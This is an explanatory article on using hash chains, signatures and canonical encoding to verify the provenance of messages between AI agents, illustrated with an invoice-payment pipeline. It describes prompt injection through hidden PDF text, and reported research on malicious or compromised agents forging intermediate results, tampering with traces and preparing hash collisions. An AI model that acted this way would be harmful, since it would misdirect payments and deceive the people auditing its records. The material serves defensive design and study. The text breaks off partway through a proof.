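# Hash chains for verifying the provenance of information passed between AI agents

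## What provenance means when AI agents pass information on

A hash chain is a sequence of records in which each record contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody edits a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next record, so anyone who rechecks the chain can detect the edit. Timestamping services and audit logs have used hash chains for decades. Developers now apply them, and similar methods, to messages between AI agents. They hope to establish the provenance of the information in those messages, meaning where it came from and which agents passed it on.

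In *PCM*, a protocol for messages that carry their own evidence, Ghosh (2026) defines an agent as any program that calls tools and sends messages. In most current systems, a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, picks the next tool, such as a database lookup, a web request or a bank transfer. In Ghosh's opening example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. It says that a person approved the refund, that the refund tests passed and that it fetched the order from a given web address. The receiving agent has only the message by which to judge these claims. The common protocols for agent traffic, Google's A2A and Anthropic's MCP, can run over channels that prove which party sent a message, but this helps little if the receiver doesn't know whether to trust the sender.

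### One invoice, four agents

A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. An outside bookkeeping firm runs agent A, which reads a PDF invoice for 4,200 euros and extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The company runs agents B and C. B matches those details to a purchase order, and C approves the payment. Agent D, at a payment provider, sends the money. D never sees the PDF. It pays after receiving a message that the invoice matches the order and that C has approved the payment. The company stores a record of each step.

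The information can go wrong in six places, starting with the source document. A fraudster might invoice the company for goods nobody delivered, or copy a real supplier's invoice and change the account number. All four agents may then work correctly and still pay the fraudster.

The next place is inside an agent, where the document itself can do the damage. A language model reads its instructions and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so a line of white text at the foot of the PDF can lead A to report a different account. This is called prompt injection, where text that an agent reads steers what it does. According to Ghosh, an adversary may steer any agent that reads a web page, an email or a tool result, which covers nearly every useful agent.

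Agents also garble information when there is no attacker. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, and they can change a claim's meaning when they rephrase it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how often meaning survived rephrasing when no one was trying to deceive. The study used claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and passed each one through five agents in a row, each told to write a concise, verified summary for the next. An automatic classifier judged 62.67 per cent of the final outputs equivalent to the original claim when one model filled all five places, and 31.33 per cent when five different models did. The models were small (four to eight billion parameters) and the mixed sequence ran in a single fixed order, so these figures may not hold for an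 invoice system built on stronger models.

The recorder is the component that writes the record. If A writes its own, the record shows what A reported, which may not be what A did. Ghosh relies heavily on this distinction. In PCM, a claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven, but a result that a separate service produced and recorded can.

Someone on the network can alter a message in transit, hold it back or resend an old one. Resending an approval can cause a second payment of 4,200 euros. Anyone who can write to the server can also alter stored messages. For example, an employee with access to the company's database could change the account number in last month's record.

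The check can fail too. D's software may skip it, compare against the wrong copy, or read the same characters differently from B's software. A German program reads "4.200" as four thousand two hundred, while an American one reads it as 4.2. Ghosh encountered this problem with network addresses, where two common parsers read 0127.0.0.1 as the addresses of different machines.

### Hashes, keys and seals

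A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, which PCM and many other systems use, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, while changing one digit of an invoice amount gives an unrelated one. Nobody has found a practical way to produce two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. But the function uses no secret, so anyone, including a forger, can compute the digest of any data, and a digest alone doesn't show who made it.

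Cryptographic keys let an agent check who sent a message. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed from a message and a secret key, and the recipient checks it with the same key. If A and B share a key, B can tell that a message with a valid tag came from A, since B did not make the tag itself. B cannot prove this to D, however, because B could have made the tag. A digital signature solves this problem by using two keys. A signs with a private key that only A holds, and others check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. Neither a MAC nor a signature shows that the sender is honest, because an agent can put a valid signature on a statement it knows is false.

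Hash chains are tamper-evident, which means that a later check can detect whether a record has been altered. People often confuse this with tamper-proof, which would mean that nobody can alter the record at all. A torn seal on a medicine bottle, for example, shows that someone has opened it but didn't stop them from doing so. The value of a check therefore depends on when it happens. If D checks the chain before it pays, it can notice a mismatch and withhold the money. If an auditor finds the mismatch six months later, it can still help them trace where the money went.

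Even detecting tampering depends on who holds the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring evidence about agents in a blockchain, points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain may provide tamper evidence but still require everyone to trust the operator. The company in the invoice example could edit a record and recompute every digest after it.

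### Five questions in one word

To check provenance, it is better to split it into five questions, because they require different tools and one of them can't be answered with cryptography.

- Are these the same bytes? Comparing digests settles this, provided the verifier has a digest it can trust.
- Are they in the same order? The links between records show whether someone has swapped two of them or taken one out of the middle.
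- From whom did they come? This takes a MAC or a signature, along with some reason to believe that the key was in the right hands.
- By when did they exist? A digest that an outside party received on Tuesday shows that the record existed by Tuesday. The record could be much older.
- Are they true and complete? No digest or signature can settle this.

Suppose D finds all four invoice records intact and in order, with the right signatures, and an outside party confirms that it received the latest digest on Tuesday. The account number can still be the thief's, because A copied it faithfully from a forged invoice. Or C may have left out a warning it had about the supplier, so D has no record of it to check.

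*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes that when a claim passes through several agents, the agents should be judged separately from the claim itself. It borrows this approach from the study of hadith, the reported sayings of the prophet Muhammad, in which scholars graded the people who had handed a report down and separately criticised its content. A perfect hash chain would help with part of judging the agents, because it can preserve the list of transmitters, but it cannot grade them.

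*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, similarly distinguishes how a record came about from how well it resists later modification. A hash chain contributes only to the latter. Wang and colleagues also note that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. B's lookup may well have triggered C's approval, but a matching order number is no evidence that the goods arrived. They found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the 71 works they surveyed. They gathered those works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so the survey is not exhaustive, but it suggests that researchers have put far more effort into recording what agents do than into protecting the records.

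Requiring the same bytes is also stricter than requiring the same meaning. "EUR 4,200" and "4,200 euros" have unrelated digests. If B summarises A's message, the digest of the summary cannot show whether the summary is fair, so it is sensible to keep A's original alongside it. In the second half of their experiment, Cao and Dou gave each agent a structured record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. Nearly 97 per cent of outputs were still equivalent after five stages with the same model, a large improvement. But the agents had to reproduce the provenance fields themselves, and between 6 and 16 per cent of outputs, depending on the stage, failed at least one of the format and provenance checks. This is a fair argument for leaving the copying to ordinary software, which copies fields without error, and using a digest to detect any faulty copy.

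### Lamport's hash chain is a different thing

"Hash chain" is also the name of an older construction, which Lamport (1981) proposed in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* so that a user could log in to a computer even if an intruder was listening on the line. The user picks a secret $x$ and applies a one-way function $F$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, a thousand times in succession. The computer stores only the final value, $F^{1000}(x)$.

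For the first login, the user sends $F^{999}(x)$. The computer applies $F$ once and, if the result matches the stored value, lets the user in and replaces the stored value with $F^{999}(x)$. The next password is $F^{998}(x)$, and the sequence continues down to $x$ itself, after which the user must choose a new secret. An eavesdropper who catches one password would have to run $F$ backwards to get the next. In a later note on *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, Lamport called this "a cute hack" and named two systems that grew out of it, the S/KEY login system and PayWord.

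Lamport's chain takes in no new data after $x$, so the user can compute all of it before the first login. The user then uses its values in reverse order, and its security depends on keeping $x$ secret. A chain of records grows forwards, takes in a new message at every step and needs no secret. In both chains, each value depends on the one before it through a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. In writing about logs and provenance, "hash chain" normally means the chain of records.

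### Records across company borders, and the law

An investigator can usually get at all the servers inside a single company, but not when A belongs to a bookkeeping firm and D to a payment provider. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with separate operators that hand a task along, each deciding what to do itself and what to pass on. No party sees the whole run. The attacks it describes include sending the next agent a false intermediate result, rewriting the user's original task, and editing the list of completed work that travels with it. In the invoice example, a compromised B could add a false entry that A had verified the supplier by telephone, and C could not detect it. In tests with one proprietary and one open-weight model, a single malicious agent could make up to 100 per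 cent of tasks fail. That is the worst result from attacks the researchers designed themselves and tested on a simplified version of such systems, so it is not an estimate of how often real deployments fail.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) start from the same division of responsibility. They propose a chronological, tamper-evident record of technical events and human approvals that remains usable when each organisation can see only its own part.

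European law requires less than that. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, "high-risk" systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product once it is on the market, and monitor the system in operation. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other cryptography.

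*What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, published by Help Net Security in April 2026, concedes that the Act doesn't use the words "tamper-proof" but argues that a log someone can silently alter is worthless as evidence. Its author, who is building a signing tool for agent logs, overstates the point, since investigators can compare an unprotected log with bank statements and other people's copies. But the concern is reasonable, because other articles of the Act require operators to keep logs for at least six months, which leaves time for someone to alter them. Two technical standards that might fill the gap, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, were still drafts when the article appeared. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* raises a different problem, that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls tend to miss failures of delegation and oversight, such as a human reviewer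 who approves everything without looking.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties from August 2026, the date many guides still give, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from 20 November 2026, confirms the two starting dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension. The Annex III areas it lists include recruitment, creditworthiness and insurance pricing. Paying invoices is not among them, so Article 12 probably would not cover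 the four agents, though it probably would if they passed along a loan applicant's credit score.

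## Building and checking a hash chain over agents' messages

The invoice in the running example produces four records, one for each agent. To chain them, the recorder computes one digest per record. If $m_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

Each digest depends on its record's content and on the previous digest, so the latest digest, called the head of the chain, commits to every record back to the first. The first record has no previous digest, so the designer picks a fixed value $h_0$, the genesis value, to use in its place.

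For each new message the recorder does four things.

1. It assembles the record. For A's message this might be the sender, the time, the record's number, the supplier, the amount and the bank account.
2. It writes the record in canonical form, the single sequence of bytes that all parties have agreed to use for that data.
3. It hashes those bytes together with the previous digest.
4. It stores the record and passes the message on to the next agent, along with the new head.

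Designs differ in where they store the digests. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a toolkit for monitoring agents, joins the previous digest to the record's bytes, hashes the result with a secret key and stores the new digest with the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, stores each record's digest in the next record instead of in the record itself, so no digest covers the latest record until another one follows. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record, which would cover D's payment, but someone then has to sign the closing record or keep its digest elsewhere, because no later record covers it.

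D can check A's digest only if D has A's record. Either C forwards all the earlier records, or D fetches them from a shared store. Forwarding is simple, but the total number of records sent grows much faster than the number of agents, from six for a line of four agents to 4,950 for a line of a hundred.

### Checking the chain

The verifier repeats the recorder's work and compares the results.

1. Set $d$ to the genesis value $h_0$.
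2. Take the next record, confirm that the previous digest written in it equals $d$, put the content into canonical form and compute $H(d, m_i)$.
3. Compare the result with the stored digest. If they differ, stop and report the record's number. If they match, the result becomes the new $d$, and the verifier goes back to step 2.
4. After the last record, compare $d$ with a copy of the head that came from outside the chain.

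Many simple verifiers leave out step 4. Without it, the holder (the party that stores the chain) can edit the chain, recompute every digest, and still pass the first three steps.

The check takes one hash per record, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the chain. This is rarely a problem. Sharif estimates that a typical record takes about 0.1 milliseconds to put into canonical form and 0.01 milliseconds to hash. At those rates, checking 10,000 records would take about 1.1 seconds, and checking a year of records at 10,000 a day would take under seven minutes. A verifier can also store the digest from its last check and start from there. Sharif advises against checking only the latest records unless an earlier check has covered the rest.

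A verifier that already trusts the previous digest can check a record by computing one hash. Quadri uses this to give more informative results than pass or fail. A "payload tamper" means a record's content doesn't match its own digest, a "chain break" means the previous digest stored in a record doesn't match its predecessor, and a "clean cut" means the predecessor is missing because the operator deleted old records on schedule. KYA treats a clean cut as normal, which is reasonable for scheduled deletion, but an employee who wants to hide January's payments might also delete those records and call it routine. The verifier therefore needs to know which records the operator was allowed to delete.

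### A toy chain

The chain below is small enough to work by hand. It is completely insecure, and nobody should use it for anything except practice. Its messages are numbers, and its "hash function" multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the message and keeps the remainder after division by 101:

$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 101, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The messages are 12, 5, 9 and 3. The last column shows what the digests would become if the first message were 13.

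| Record | Message | Calculation | Digest | Digest if the first message is 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 × 12 + 5 = 89 | 89 | 96 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 × 89 + 9 = 632 | 26 | 75 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 × 26 + 3 = 185 | 84 | 23 |

Suppose a forger changes only the first message, to 13. The verifier computes 13, finds 12 in storage and stops at record 1. If the forger also changes the stored digest to 13, record 1 passes, but the check fails at record 2, where the verifier computes 96 and finds 89. If the forger corrects every digest to the end of the chain, the head becomes 23, and a verifier who kept a copy of the old head, 84, will notice the change. In Sharif's design, records don't hold their own digests, so the verifier can't detect a change to the first message alone until record 2.

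Changing one message alters every later digest only if someone recomputes them. If a forger edits only the first message, records 2 to 4 still agree with the stored 12 and with one another. The only mismatch is at the edited record, which helps an investigator find the change.

The same arithmetic also exposes inserted, deleted and reordered messages. If someone inserts the message 4 after the first record, the new record's digest is 7 × 12 + 4 = 88. The next record would need the digest 15, but it has 89. If someone deletes the 5, the 9 directly follows the first record and needs the digest 93, but it has 26. Swapping the second and third records causes the same mismatch, because the 9 again follows the first record.

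Deleting the last record causes no mismatch, since 12, 89 and 26 still form a valid chain. Only a head or a record count from outside the chain would show that a record is missing. In this toy example, a forger can also choose a second message that cancels out the change to the first, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

### Turning records into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, so agents must convert the names, dates and amounts they exchange to bytes before hashing them. If two different records convert to the same bytes, a forger can replace one with the other and still pass the check. An unaltered chain can fail the check if two machines convert the same record to different bytes.

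The simplest mistake is to join fields without marking where each one ends. In a payment record, the reference INV-7 with the amount 14200 becomes INV-714200, and so does the reference INV-71 with the amount 4200. A forger could swap one for the other without changing any digest.

A separator between fields helps only if it can't appear inside them. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a format for archives of agent sessions, at first joined fields with colons, but switched to JSON in April 2026 because different field values could collide. Its short form for recording the state of one web page still joins five fields with vertical bars, and the checking procedure for that form has no step that rejects a bar inside a field. It is safer to write each field's length in front of it, or to use fixed-length fields such as digests.

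JSON marks the boundaries between fields but allows the same data to be written in many ways. Almost every program treats `{"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR","amount":4200}` as the same data, but their digests are unrelated. Adding spaces also changes the digest, as does writing 4200 as 4200.0 or 4.2e3.

RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, removes this freedom. As Ghosh summarises it, the scheme sorts the names in each object, writes every number in its shortest exact form and escapes as few characters as possible. All three spellings of the amount become 4200. Both PCM and Agent Audit Trail use the scheme.

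RFC 8785 has limits that matter for invoices. It treats numbers as floating-point values, which can't represent every integer above $2^{53}$, so the reference numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 end up with the same canonical form. PCM rejects integers of that size, and long references belong in text fields anyway. RFC 8785 also leaves text unchanged, which can cause a different problem. The "ü" in "Müller" can be one character, or a "u" followed by a separate mark for the dots. The two versions look identical on screen but have different digests. If one company's database converts between them, the chain will fail even though nobody has tampered with it.

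AIVS sorts the names and removes the spaces but has no rule for numbers, even though every record contains a time in fractional seconds. If an action falls on a whole second, Python would normally write the time as 1710252645.0 and JavaScript as 1710252645. A verifier written in JavaScript could then wrongly report tampering in an untouched archive.

#### The date that was also text

Quadri found a subtler problem in KYA. Its software converted any value that JSON couldn't represent, such as a date, into text before hashing it. A date and the same date written as text therefore had the same digest, so an attacker could replace one with the other and the chain would still pass verification. The replacement looks harmless to a person, but a payment program that compares due dates may crash on text or compare it alphabetically.

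KYA fixed this in 15 lines by wrapping each such value in an object that also holds the name of its type, so a date and its text no longer hash the same. Anyone copying this fix should also reject ordinary data that has the same shape as the wrapper, because an attacker could otherwise write an object that hashes exactly like a wrapped date.

#### Tags and versions

A similar confusion can arise between whole records. If C sends both draft recommendations and final approvals, and both consist of an invoice number and an amount, the bytes of a draft could pass for those of an approval. A domain tag, which is a short label inside the hashed bytes that identifies the kind of data, prevents this. PCM needs such tags because it uses the same key to sign messages and grants, which are records of delegated permission. Each kind has its own tag, so a signature on one is not valid for the other. KYA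 uses a tag as its genesis value.

Legitimate changes to the record format can also make verification fail. Sharif's formula hashes the previous record with all the fields it had when the recorder stored it. If a later database upgrade adds an empty "department" field to every old record, none of the old digests will match, and the verifier can't distinguish this from forgery. The best protection is to keep the exact bytes that the recorder hashed, and to include a version number in them so that the verifier can apply the right rules.

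Stone's change from colons to JSON created this problem for AIVS. Verifiers have to read a version number to learn which method to use, but the number is in a separate file that neither the digests nor the signature covers. Anyone who can edit the archive can therefore make a valid archive fail verification by changing the number.

### One text, two readings

Two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. Suppose a message contains the "account" field twice, first with the supplier's account and then with a thief's. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so B could match the supplier's account to the order while D pays the thief. If D checks the digest over the raw bytes, it will still match, because nobody has altered the message.

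Ghosh collected a list of such disagreements while building PCM:

- The number 1e400 is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. One JSON parser rejects it, while another reads it as infinity.
- In a web address with a backslash and an @ sign between two host names, a browser goes to the first host and a generic address parser picks out the second.
- Python treats the value "true" as equal to the number 1. A verifier that used Python's comparison would accept a person's approval of one as approval of the other.
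- A certain test command, with carefully placed quotation marks, looks like a single command to a Python library. The Unix shell runs it as two, and the second always succeeds, so the tests seem to pass whatever happens.

Ghosh reports that in each case an earlier draft left the matter to a software library, and that at least one verifier then accepted something that was false or that another verifier rejected. An attacker needs to find only one such verifier.

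PCM accepts a text only if it belongs to a deliberately narrow set that all the known parsers read the same way. If a claim depends on a web address outside that set, PCM marks the claim as unproven and tells the sender how to rewrite it. PCM rejects messages with duplicate names or with numbers like 1e400 before any other check.

This is less convenient, since honest senders will sometimes have to resend a message, but it seems well worth it for payments. The rule's weakness is that it covers only the parsers its designers thought of. Ghosh also publishes 187 test cases with the expected results, and two separately written verifiers pass all of them. Before the rule on numbers was added, the verifiers disagreed on five of 879 messages in a trial, all because of values like 1e400. Test cases of this kind are probably the most useful thing a designer can publish, because prose rules are easy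 to misread.

### Conversations that branch and merge

The formula assumes that each record has exactly one successor. Conversations with language models often break this assumption, because a user may ask for a second answer to the same question or edit an earlier one, and an agent may retry a failed step. Two records then follow the same predecessor, and the chain becomes a tree. In the toy chain, if both 9 and 4 follow the second record, one branch continues with the digest 26 and the other with 21.

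*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript system for this situation. Each record holds a question, its answer and the digest of its parent record. When a user regenerates an answer, VCT keeps the old one and starts a new branch from the same parent. Within a branch, the check works as it does in a simple chain.

A verifier who sees one intact branch still can't tell whether others exist. VCT therefore combines the last digests of all the branches in a Merkle tree, which hashes digests together in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The root commits to every branch, and proving that a branch belongs under it takes only a handful of digests, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of branches. A second tree combines the roots of all the user's conversations, and both the user and the server sign its root.

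When the user extends a branch, VCT recomputes only the digests on the path from that branch to the top. When the user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces it with a marker that still commits to the earlier state. In a test with 21 kilobytes of text, the extra data took up 0.9 per cent of storage.

Merging is the opposite case. Suppose the company adds an agent E, which screens the supplier for sanctions while B matches the order. C approves the payment only after hearing from both, so C's record should contain both digests:

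$$h_C = H(h_B, h_E, m_C)$$

B's and E's records each contain the digest of A's, so the records form a directed acyclic graph. It is directed because every link runs from a record to an earlier one, and acyclic because no path of links leads back to where it started. A loop would require a record to contain a digest that already depends on that record, and nobody can construct such a record if the hash function is good. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, links merged changes this way. VCT also merges, but it combines the changes a user makes on several devices.

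Checking a graph takes only a little more care than checking a chain. The verifier checks each record after all of its parents, and the work grows with the number of records and links. The canonical form must fix the order of the parent digests. Otherwise, two correct programs could compute different values for the same merge. The graph also contains less information about order than a chain. It shows that B and E both acted before C, but not which of them acted first.

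A chain can fork by accident if two programs read the same head at the same moment and each adds a record to it. KYA keeps a separate chain for each customer and task, and uses database locks so that only one program at a time can extend a given chain. With databases that lack suitable locks, it allows only one writer per chain. Quadri reports that 20 programs working at once completed about 1,800 operations a second and left every chain intact.

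Sharif forbids branches within a session. An agent that splits its work must start a new session for each part, and the record that hands over the work must name the new session. This keeps each chain simple, but the link is weak because it is only a name, not a digest. Someone could replace the entire sanctions session with another of the same name, and the main chain would still pass. To prevent this, the new session could begin with the digest of the record that started it, and the main chain could later record the new session's final digest.

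### Log formats proposed in 2026

Agent Audit Trail and AIVS are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. Each is one author's proposal, not a standard, so a company that claims to "comply" with either is only following that proposal. Drafts expire after six months unless the author renews them, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif labels Agent Audit Trail as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for Sharif's March version lists no intended status. Sharif's August revision expires on 19 February 2027, and the current version of AIVS expires on 8 March 2027.

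The two formats record quite different things.

| | Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | AIVS (Stone) |
|---|---|---|
| What the digest covers | The whole previous record | Seven fields of the record |
| Inputs and outputs | Digests only, with the raw data elsewhere | Full or shortened text, outside the digest |
| Result of the action | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | An error message, outside the digest |
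| Identity | Agent's identifier and software version in every record | Public key in the archive |
| Links | Previous digest and previous record's identifier | Previous digest and running number |
| Genesis value | Null | Empty text |
| Signature | Optional, one per record | Optional, one per session |

The most important difference is in the first two rows. AIVS hashes seven fields: the record's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the cost of the action, the time and the previous digest. Stone leaves out the inputs, outputs and error messages so that software can shorten or censor them without breaking the chain. But the supplier's bank account number would be in those fields. If someone replaced it in A's record, every digest and signature would still match, and the verification program would report that the session proof is "intact and unmodified".

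This is a serious flaw in a format meant as evidence. Stone also describes the stored source code of any JavaScript an agent runs as cryptographic proof of what ran, but the chain doesn't cover the field that contains the code. AIVS allows each archive to contain a digest of the whole previous archive, which would expose such an edit, but this is optional and leaves the latest archive unprotected. It would be better to hash the full inputs and outputs and include their digests among the covered fields.

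Sharif's format requires records of tool calls to contain a digest of the data sent, and records of replies to contain a digest of the data received. The raw data must stay out of the log for privacy, so an auditor has to get it from another system. If that system has lost the data, the digest shows only that some data once existed.

Deletion is harder for Agent Audit Trail. If a person uses a legal right to have data erased, Sharif proposes replacing the record with a marker that keeps the old record's digest, so that verifiers can accept the mismatch. The chain doesn't cover the marker's own contents, such as the reason for the deletion, and the marker keeps the old signature, which no longer matches anything. A holder could use such a marker to remove an embarrassing record, so a verifier ought to ask for separate evidence that someone requested the erasure.

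AIVS archives include the program that checks them, so the recipient needs only a standard installation of Python. But a forger who can rewrite the archive can also make the program always report success, so recipients should get the verifier from somewhere else. Stone offers a separate copy, though mainly for organisations that don't allow staff to run bundled programs.

In the August revision, Sharif added a required field that says whether the recorder wrote a record before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards can't show that a check took place in time to stop a payment. C's refusal of an invoice, for example, must be recorded before anything else happens. Another new field names the recorder whenever it isn't the agent itself. Both additions are sensible, but the digest will still match if the recorder falsely writes "before" after the payment has been made. *AGTP-LOG*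 (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, goes further by having the platform that runs the log sign the entries, so that an agent can't forge its own.

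## Which hash property stops which forgery

To change a record and still pass verification, a forger has to find different bytes with the same digest. A chain is secure only if nobody can find such bytes, which always exist because a hash function turns unlimited possible inputs into a limited number of digests. Bellare and Rogaway illustrate this with SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests. There are $2^{256}$ messages of 256 bits but only $2^{160}$ digests, so an average of $2^{96}$ of those messages share each digest.

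According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency, an approved hash function $H$ should have three properties:

- Preimage resistance: given a digest $y$, nobody can feasibly find an input $x$ with $H(x) = y$.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input $x$, nobody can feasibly find a different input $x'$ with $H(x') = H(x)$.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $H(x) = H(x')$.

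The attacker chooses both inputs in a collision, which makes collisions much easier to find than second preimages.

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, make these definitions exact by treating each as a game. For preimage resistance, a referee draws a message $M$ of $m$ bits at random and gives an attacker $A$ only its digest. The attacker wins by returning any message with that digest. For a fixed function, the chance of winning is

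$$\Pr\left[M \leftarrow \{0,1\}^m;\; M' \leftarrow A(H(M)) \,:\, H(M') = H(M)\right]$$

and the function is preimage-resistant if this chance is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time.

Collision resistance is harder to define. It can't mean that no fast program outputs a collision, because a short program that prints two colliding inputs for SHA-256 certainly exists, even though nobody knows how to write it. Rogaway and Shrimpton avoid this problem by defining collision resistance for a function drawn at random from a large family, though they concede that SHA-1 doesn't naturally belong to one. When engineers call SHA-256 collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows a feasible way to find a collision.

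Anyone who finds a second preimage has also found a collision, so collision resistance normally implies second-preimage resistance. Rogaway and Shrimpton show that it also implies preimage resistance, despite the common claim that it doesn't, unless the function barely shortens its input. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged has no collisions but is trivial to reverse. If someone could reverse a function that shortens 512 bits to 256, they could hash a random input and then find a preimage of the result. About $2^{256}$ inputs share each digest, so the preimage would almost certainly differ from the original input, and the two would form a collision.

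### What each attack costs

An attacker who knows no weakness in the hash function can only try one input after another. Each trial has a 1 in $2^n$ chance of producing a given $n$-bit digest, so finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about $2^n$ trials. Finding a collision takes far fewer, because each new digest can match any of the earlier ones. After $q$ trials there are about $q^2/2$ pairs, and a match becomes likely once that number approaches $2^n$. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) gives the expected number of trials for a collision as $\sqrt{\pi/2} \cdot 2^{n/2}$.

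| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Trials for an $n$-bit digest | Trials for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | A digest | $2^n$ | $2^{256}$ |
| Second preimage | An input and its digest | $2^n$ | $2^{256}$, fewer for very long inputs |
| Collision | Nothing | $2^{n/2}$ | $2^{128}$ |

Even $2^{128}$ trials are infeasible. Stevens and colleagues measured about $2^{31}$ SHA-1 computations a second on one K80 graphics card. A billion of these cards computing SHA-256 at the same speed would need roughly five trillion years to finish.

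A second-preimage attack takes less work on very long inputs because SHA-256 splits its input into 64-byte blocks and mixes them one at a time into an intermediate value, so a long message produces many intermediate values. *Second Preimages on n-Bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2n Work* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2005) describes a search for a block that leads to any one of these values, after which the rest of the original message can follow unchanged. The new beginning is shorter than the one it replaces, which would normally change the hash because SHA-256 also hashes the message's length at the end. The attacker therefore starts with an opening that can be stretched to many different lengths without changing its intermediate value, and uses it to restore the original length.

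Kelsey and Schneier's second-preimage attack on an $n$-bit hash takes about $k \cdot 2^{n/2+1} + 2^{n-k+1}$ steps for a message of $2^k$ blocks. NIST lists the second-preimage strength of SHA-256 as 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks, which gives 242 bits for a one-megabyte record and 250 bits for a four-kilobyte record. Kelsey and Schneier thought their attack probably had no practical impact, since it always takes at least as much work as finding a collision.

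### Who needs which attack

An employee who wants to change the account number in a record that agent A wrote last month needs a second preimage, because the record and its digest are already fixed. So does an agent that rewrites another agent's completed work, which Laws and colleagues call trace tampering.

A forger may also have a digest without the data behind it. If the system that holds the raw data for an Agent Audit Trail log loses the invoice, a forger could try to invent a document that matches the remaining digest, which requires finding a preimage.

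An agent that writes its own record has an easier task. It can prepare two versions before anyone sees either, so it needs only a collision, which is a pair of different records with the same digest. The bookkeeping firm behind A could create one record with the supplier's account and another with its own, both with the same digest, then show the first to B and C and the second to D. When D hashes its copy, it gets the digest that C approved, and C's signature on that digest is valid for both versions.

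An honest company's agent can also end up in this position. Laws et al. consider both agents that are malicious when they join and agents that an attacker takes over later, for example by prompt injection. The attacker controls what the agent writes after the takeover and can supply a record prepared elsewhere.

Two meaningless strings with the same digest would be no use to the firm. It needs two plausible invoices, and for this it would use a chosen-prefix collision. As Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, describe it, the attacker starts with two texts $P$ and $P'$ and computes additions $M$ and $M'$ such that

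$$H(P \,\|\, M) = H(P' \,\|\, M')$$

where $\|$ means that one text follows the other. $P$ could contain the supplier's account and $P'$ the firm's. The additions look random, so the firm would hide them in an attached image or a reference field. Functions like SHA-1 and SHA-256 process their input block by block, so the firm can then add the same ending to both versions and the digests will still match.

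The attacker must know everything that comes before the additions. Leurent and Peyrin point out that an unpredictable serial number near the start of a web certificate therefore prevents the attack. The previous digest can protect a hash chain in the same way if it comes first in the hashed bytes. C can't start computing a collision until B's record exists, and may then have only seconds to answer.

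A's record follows the genesis value. If that value is fixed and public, A has no deadline and can spend months preparing a collision. Someone other than A could remove this advantage with almost no extra work by choosing a random genesis value for each payment.

A format that sorts fields by name can remove this protection for the other agents too. A field called "attachment" comes before one called "previous", so an attacker can prepare a collision in the attachment without knowing the previous digest, which is part of the ending that both colliding records share. Hashing the previous digest before the rest of the record, as the formula $H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$ suggests, avoids this problem. But it only limits the time an attacker has, so the chain still needs a hash function with no practical collision attack.

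### Why a trusted head exposes every change

A short proof shows that someone who changes a chain but keeps its head must have broken the hash function. The proof assumes that the verifier has a trustworthy copy of the head, kept where the holder can't change it, and that the canonical form is unambiguous, so different records never become the same bytes.

Take two chains that pass verification, start from the genesis value $h_0$, and end in the same head. The first has records $m_1, \ldots, m_r$ and digests $h_1, \ldots, h_r$. The second has records $m'_1, \ldots, m'_s$ and digests $h'_1, \ldots, h'_s$, with $r \le s$ and $h_r = h'_s$.

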